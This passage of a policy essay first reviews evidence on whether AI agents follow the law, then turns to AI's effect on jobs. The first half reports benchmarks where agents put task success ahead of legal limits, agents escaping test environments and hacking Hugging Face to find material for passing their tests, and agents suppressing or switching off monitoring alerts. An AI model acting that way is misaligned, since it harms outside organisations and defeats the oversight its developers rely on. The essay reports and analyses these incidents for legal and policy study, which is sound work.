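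Each test involved a single step, whereas a real claims agent might take 50, and an early step might be illegal only because of a later one. The limited tools made it easier to verify whether an action was lawful, but they also made the tests less like work in a real office. The creators also say that the way they generated additional requests lowered the quality of those requests. Developers have released many models since October 2025, and some may do better.

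*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tests whether AI agents comply with US copyright law, which matters for commercial work such as building a website or writing marketing material. It found that agents tend to put task performance ahead of legal limits. This looks more like a failure to act on the law than a failure to know it, although an agent that copies a photograph may not have considered who owns it. An agent that doesn't notice the problem may only need a reminder to check the licence, while one that notices and copies the photograph anyway needs different training or a filter that blocks the copying.

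Checking only the finished work also makes it easy to miss violations. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) takes its title from the principle that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. An insurer that judges its agents by how many claims they settle correctly will reward an agent that gets the right answer after opening files it had no permission to read. The paper introduces MAC-Bench, a benchmark that puts groups of agents in situations where they can't both succeed at the task and follow the rules. It then examines the record of every step, including whether an agent checked its authorisation and limited the data it looked at. This seems a much better way to test a claims agent than checking only whether it paid the right amount.

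All these tests are artificial, which could bias the results in either direction. An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects someone to check, or worse if it treats the exercise as a game in which nobody can be hurt and only the score matters. The test results alone don't show which of these has happened.

Passing tests also doesn't rule out rare violations. If an agent breaks no rules in 300 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its true violation rate is below 1%. But a 1% rate would still mean 2,000 violations a year across the insurer's 200,000 claims.

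### Agents that broke into other organisations

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents allegedly took part. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days. Its investigators believe the agents were looking for material that would help them pass their test, rather than trying to solve the problem they had been set.

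Supporters of law-following AI worry about this kind of crime, committed to achieve a harmless goal. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted it. If 700 employees had taken part, one of them would probably have told a manager. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office.

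Other AI companies have had similar incidents. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, and that Anthropic found its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which hadn't noticed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, and Google later made a similar disclosure.

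The Anthropic case is hard to judge because the models may have mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left some test environments connected. A security tester whose employer sends him to break into a practice network, but gives him the address of a real one, has made a mistake and probably hasn't committed a crime. Similarly, an agent could know the law, intend to obey it, and still break into somebody's computer because it was wrong about the facts. The OpenAI agents are harder to excuse this way because they had left the environment they were supposed to work in.

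These incidents had real victims, so they are less artificial than benchmarks in some ways. But the best-documented ones happened during testing, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards on its models. Developers have a good reason to do this, since they can't learn how dangerous a model might be if it refuses every dangerous task. The insurer would buy a different product, with safeguards in place. So the incidents are strong evidence that capable agents may break the law to reach a goal when little stops them, but weak evidence about how often a claims agent would. They also don't show whether designing agents to follow the law works, because these agents weren't designed that way.

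### If a person had done it

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. An OpenAI employee who did what the company's agents did would very likely have committed that crime. OpenAI would also have been liable for the employee's conduct, as the law professor Gabriel Weil points out, quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*.

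An agent, however, can't be a defendant. Kolt calls agents de facto subjects of law because their behaviour either complies with a rule or breaks it, whether or not a court can hold them responsible. Similarly, according to the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), about a federal appeals court, a reader's AI agent can't violate hacking law but the reader might.

A prosecutor would therefore need to find a person or company with the necessary state of mind. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Mondaq suggests that a company might be liable under the Act's recklessness provision if it switched off safeguards while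 leaving a connection to the outside. But that provision still requires someone to access the computer intentionally, and only the resulting damage can be reckless. It would be hard to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the access.

Civil claims look more promising. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner didn't want anyone mauled but knew it could happen. Nelson wasn't sure how far the comparison applies to AI models. It probably applies better now than it did in July, because a company can no longer plausibly claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. Calo makes the same point about future lawsuits.

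### Who has answered for the attacks?

Federal authorities have shown little interest in prosecuting AI companies for attacks the companies didn't intend. The FBI had announced no investigation by late September. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes, which would exclude a careless developer. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI and called its leaders' decisions "reckless". As a senator, Hawley can demand documents and embarrass the company, but he can't fine it.

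Hugging Face itself could have sued, since the hacking law lets victims seek damages. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said at the end of July that companies should be accountable for such mistakes but that Hugging Face wouldn't take legal action for now.

State officials have gone furthest. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). California opened a formal investigation, issued subpoenas and sued on 16 November.

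California's case is a good test of whether existing law is flexible enough, because it doesn't depend on what an AI agent intended. The state relies on two general laws. One forbids unfair competition, which in California includes unlawful and misleading business practices. The state says OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. The other law covers public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms a community or many people. Here the state argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its value to society. Society does badly need tests of dangerous models, as OpenAI could reply, but that is mainly a reason to contain the tests better.

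The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants up to two named defendants to pay $2,500 each for every violation it proves. Two defendants would together owe $400,000 if the court counted 80 violations, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and is seeking a court order that would change how the company tests models. The order could matter more than the money because it would affect every later test.

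OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). It also says it has published reports and strengthened its safeguards. When California sued, four months after the attack, no court had ruled on any of the allegations or held anyone responsible.

### More than 80 incidents, but out of how many?

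According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not necessarily all successful attacks, because an agent can escape its test environment without harming anyone.

We can't calculate a violation rate from this figure without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty incidents in 10,000 test runs would be 0.8%, a terrible record for agents that can attack hospitals or banks. Eighty in 10 million would be one in 125,000. That might still be too many if each run could do serious damage, but it would be a very different finding about how agents normally behave. Knowing the number of runs may not be enough either, because 700 agents took part in a single incident.

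The number of incidents is also uncertain. California says OpenAI had made only 27 public by the time of the lawsuit, about a third of those it had admitted to investigators. The state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted documents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public. In one case, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that the agents had been testing Hugging Face's defences as early as May. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers told Reuters that the activity went beyond what the company had described.

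Companies can't report what their monitoring misses. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. AI monitoring may be unavoidable when agents take thousands of actions a day, but it works badly if an agent can interfere with the system watching it. According to the lawsuit, as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

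Some evidence suggests that detection has improved. On 20 September another OpenAI agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. By California's account, OpenAI detected this within minutes, compared with days in July. But nothing stopped the training run automatically, and it continued for two hours until people intervened, which is enough time for an agent working at the July pace to do a lot.

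### Evidence that would settle the matter

The most useful tests would measure whether a model knows the law, can apply it and obeys it in the same situation. Researchers could ask a model whether an insurer may threaten to reveal a policyholder's medical history, then show it a letter in which another agent makes that threat and ask whether the letter is lawful. Finally, they could give the model the file and have it handle the claim itself, with a deadline and a settlement target. If it answered both questions correctly and still made the threat, more legal training would be unlikely to help.

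Researchers could run the final stage with and without an instruction to obey the law, to see whether a reminder is enough. They could also run it with a weak and a strong incentive to settle, to see whether the reminder still works when the incentive is strong. To make the test harder for the agent to recognise, they could build it from real claims files with the names changed and mix it into the agent's ordinary work.

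Supporters of law-following AI also need a direct comparison. A developer could train two versions of the same model, one to follow the law and one to follow only its user's instructions, and let outside researchers test both on new tasks. If the first version broke the law much less often, even under pressure, that would be the best evidence yet that the design works. If the difference disappeared whenever the tasks appeared to be unmonitored, regulators would have good reason not to rely on the design.

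Results for the people affected are just as important. If agents wrongly refuse 2 claims in 1,000 and human handlers wrongly refused 5, policyholders are better off with the agents, even though the agents sometimes break the law. The comparison should still count serious violations separately, because one case of extortion is worse than several late letters.

Once agents are at work, a state examiner could check a random sample of an insurer's claims, including the record of each step. If she found no serious violations in 3,000 claims, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000, or 200 a year at an insurer that handles 200,000 claims annually. But examiners would need to check 600,000 claims and find no extortion to be equally confident that agents extort fewer than one policyholder in 200,000. That is three years of this insurer's claims, so regulators would have to pool results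 from many insurers. Each insurer would have to report its incidents and the number of claims its agents had handled.

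## Is AI displacing people faster than existing law can absorb?

Even if the insurer's AI agents obeyed every law, they would still have taken over the work of 300 people. How urgently new law is needed depends on how fast AI is displacing people elsewhere. If few people lose their roles each year, layoff notice and unemployment benefits may support most of them until they find other work, and legislators have time to wait for better evidence. Waiting does more harm if many people lose their roles, or if those affected don't qualify for notice or benefits.

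As of late 2026, layoffs attributed to AI look small enough for existing law to handle. But the strongest evidence of displacement concerns young people whom employers never hired, and existing law does very little for them.

### Missing jobs for young workers

The most detailed US evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to automation by language models, and compares how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

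Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of mass displacement. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell in the two most exposed groups of occupations. For every 1,000 workers of that age in November 2022, about 570 worked in those two groups. By June 2026, that number had fallen to about 507. If those jobs had grown by 10%, as the less exposed jobs did, there would have been 627, so the shortfall is 120 jobs, or 19%. The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15% in July 2025, so the gap has widened. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

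Employers opened this gap mainly by hiring less. Since 2022, young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, just like those in other occupations. However, a study of California benefit claims, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, tentatively found more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. Overall, the invented insurer's hiring freeze still looks more typical than the dismissal of its whole claims department.

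Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, which separate tasks people hand over to the model from tasks they work on with it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but not in those where they mostly work with the model. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing some junior staff.

Still, the study doesn't show that AI caused the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees, the difference between the most and least exposed groups falls from about 18 percentage points to 9 and is only weakly statistically significant. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI may hurt graduates in particular because it is good at what they learned at university. It is hard to tell which, because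 no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates.

ADP's customers also differ from other employers. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 points and could be zero, compared with 13 points in ADP's payroll sample. Both sources show similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing faster than others. So insurers and banks may well be hiring fewer young people while hospitals and schools hire some of those they turn away.

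### Is remote work to blame?

Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, which gives them a reason to hire experienced people instead. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) think this explains much of what other researchers have attributed to AI. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025.

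The jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with, so researchers who measure only one may attribute the other's effect to it. When Lambert and Schindler analyzed each separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of about 5 points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

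The timing also suggests that AI is not the only cause. Junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, as the Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. A New York Fed analysis found that remote work, not AI, explained the rise in unemployment among young graduates, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

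Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and the gap between the most and least exposed occupations fell only from 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. The two teams may disagree because Brynjolfsson's team used payrolls and workers' ages, while Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and the seniority of each job.

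Both explanations are probably partly right. Remote work better explains why the decline started early, and AI better explains why it affected file clerks. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, and they don't rule out large effects of AI on the labour market. But the cause matters for legislation. If the insurer stopped hiring graduates because nobody was in the office to train them, a law about AI would not help. Better management might, which is why Lambert and Schindler see their finding as grounds for optimism.

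Fortune (2026) reports that the junior share of new hires is 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in each of the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The last three protect workers against dismissal more than the United States does, so such protection doesn't seem to prevent a decline in junior hiring, whatever its cause.

Other foreign evidence is mixed. A British study found that firms highly exposed to AI had cut employment, mostly in junior jobs. A Danish study linked surveys of workers' AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Lambert and Schindler, who cite both, suggest that studies of actual use may find smaller effects because they are less likely to confuse the effects of AI with those of remote work.

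### Graduates who found other work

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026 to check whether more graduates were unemployed, as one might expect if employers had stopped hiring young people for exposed jobs. According to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026), 7.3% of graduates aged 22 to 25 who had not gone on to further study were unemployed, which is within the range of earlier summers, from 6.3% in 2022 to 7.8% in 2024.

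Unemployment among young graduates also didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then counted people as unemployed if they wanted a job but were left out of the official measure. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026.

These results are compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who would have become a claims handler but now works in a café has lost an opportunity but is not unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, suggests this is happening. Among new graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. If these graduates were a fifth of the total, a 5-point fall would change the overall rate by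 one point. That is less than the difference between the summers of 2022 and 2024, so a national survey could easily miss it.

The effects may also have only just begun. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI to detect its effects on graduates, and they say later classes could be hit harder if use keeps growing. Finding out will take more years of data.

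### What employers report

Employers' own explanations for job cuts suggest faster change. They attributed 142,393 announced cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, 21% of all the cuts counted by Challenger, Gray and Christmas, according to the German market report *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). In the same months of 2025, they attributed 54,694 cuts to AI, less than 5% of the total (BenefitsPRO, 2025).

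AI's share of job cuts rose partly because other cuts fell. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives a total of 692,510 cuts, down 41% from 2025, and more than half of that drop came from the end of a wave of government cuts. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12%, still more than double the previous year's share.

The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. It was 38,579 in May, according to CME Group (2026). In November it was 20,992, more than 16 times October's figure, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). October's figure must have been about 1,300. AI's ability to replace people can't have grown that much in a month, so the count depends heavily on when a few large companies announce cuts.

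The firm's count can overstate AI's part because it includes planned cuts, some of which will take years or never happen. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Companies may also cite AI because investors would rather hear about a reorganisation around AI than about overhiring or falling sales. And a company may dismiss people to pay for AI that can't yet do their work.

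But the count can also understate AI's role. It largely misses jobs that disappear when employers don't replace people who leave, which seems to be the main way young workers lose out. An employer might also cite economic conditions for a cut that was possible only because AI let the remaining staff do more. The lack of New York layoff notices citing AI suggests that some employers may also prefer not to mention it.

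Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, more than in any previous month, including November 2008, during the financial crisis. Their total for the year was 13,921, up 133%, according to Blumenfeld. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that insurers and makers of consumer products, "not just technology companies", were now citing AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). That makes the invented insurer a more typical employer than it would have been a year earlier.

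How many more people AI could displace depends partly on how many firms have yet to adopt it. Employ America reports that 3.7% of firms in the Census Bureau's business survey said they used AI in September 2023. The share had reached about 22% by the summer of 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August. The bureau changed its question in November 2025, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes, so part of the rise since 2023 may come from the wording.

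Most firms still don't report using AI, which could mean that most of the displacement is yet to come or that adoption is slow enough for legislators to keep up. The share of firms using AI doesn't show which, because it counts a bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot the same as an insurer that automates its claims. Adoption also doesn't always reduce employment. According to Infobae, the economist Anders Humlum told NPR that the firms spending the most on AI subscriptions are also hiring the most. However, growing firms can more easily afford both.

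### Eight months to find another job

Existing law can cope with displacement if it supports people until they find comparable work. A US worker who gets 60 days' notice of a layoff can usually claim unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks afterward. That gives her about eight months to find a job, but the last six may be hard because benefits replace only part of her wages.

Whether eight months is enough depends mostly on how fast other employers are hiring. Suppose each of the insurer's 300 handlers has a 25% chance of finding a job in any month they are still looking. After eight months, about 30 would still be looking. If the chance were 10%, about 129 would be. The same law would work fairly well in the first case and badly in the second, although the insurer dismissed 300 people in both.

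Existing law can probably handle the layoffs for now. The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI amount to about one for every 1,200 people in the labour force, and unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026. But low unemployment makes finding a new job look easier than it is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that hiring and separations have fallen since 2022 across all age groups. Few people are losing their jobs, but those who do may struggle to find another. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* argues that job losses from AI show up before the jobs it creates, so new jobs may also come too late for these workers.

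Retraining is the usual answer for people who can't find similar work, but a handler who starts a one-year course on the day she loses her job runs out of benefits halfway through. GovAI also doubts that training programmes could expand quickly enough, a concern that would matter more if layoffs rose sharply.

It is also unclear what a course should teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach in a classroom. Mid-career and senior employment grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through experience. The first pattern disappears when they control for education, so it is only suggestive. But if it is real, a classroom course could train handlers in what AI already does well. They would learn more from a paid job with an experienced colleague, but employers now seem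 less willing to offer beginners such jobs.

AI might make that training cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a study of customer-support staff in which an AI assistant raised productivity and helped novices much more than experienced workers. If an employer hired a handler into a new field, she might therefore become useful sooner.

The graduates the insurer never hired get none of this support. So even if existing law can absorb the layoffs, it mostly doesn't cover reduced hiring, which is the kind of displacement with the best evidence.

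### Changes that job figures miss

If the insurer kept all 300 handlers but had them approve whatever its AI agents proposed, hardly any of the usual figures would change. The table shows what each source would record in the three versions of the insurer's story.

| Source | 300 handlers dismissed | Hiring freeze | Handlers stay but AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | Job losses | Fewer new hires | Nothing |
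| Graduate unemployment | Little, since most handlers aren't recent graduates | Only graduates who find no other work | Nothing |
| Announced job cuts | The cuts and the employer's stated reason | Only if the employer announces a plan to shrink | Nothing |
| Census question on AI use | That the insurer uses AI | That the insurer uses AI | That the insurer uses AI |

Anthropic's usage records come closest to measuring the last case, because they separate tasks handed to AI from tasks people work on with it. But they cover only Anthropic's models, and they don't show who has authority over the decision. A claims handler who asks Claude to summarise a file can still decide the claim herself. If she approves every refusal Claude recommends, she has handed over the decision too, but the usage records might look the same.

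A better measure would count how many decisions software makes in practice, including those that a person formally approves but almost never changes. No official U.S. statistics appear to do this. Legislators who wait for job figures to show a problem could therefore miss this kind of displacement completely.

### How long would legislators have to wait?

Those who want to wait can cite stable graduate unemployment, the lack of widespread job losses and the possibility that remote work explains much of the fall in junior hiring. EPI's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less exposed to AI, which suggests that AI isn't the main cause of the weak job market. Those who want new law now can cite a gap that has widened for more than three years and comes from hiring, which layoff law doesn't cover.

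Which laws make sense depends on what happens to layoffs and hiring. If layoffs rise in exposed occupations, longer notice and longer benefits would become more urgent. If layoffs stay low while the hiring gap keeps widening, those measures would do little, and requiring reports on hiring and helping employers pay to train beginners would make more sense. If the gap closes once employers bring junior staff back to the office, new laws about AI and jobs would look premature.

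The new reporting laws will provide only some of this information. Connecticut is already collecting it and California will start in January 2027, but both states cover only layoffs large enough to require a notice. The first figures on unfilled jobs would come from New York at the end of June 2028, if the governor signs the bill on her desk.

By then, two more classes will have graduated. If the gap for young workers kept growing as it did from July 2025 to June 2026, it would be about 28%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no such forecast, and the trend could easily slow or reverse. But they update their figures every month, so legislators who prefer to wait could decide now how large a gap would change their minds.
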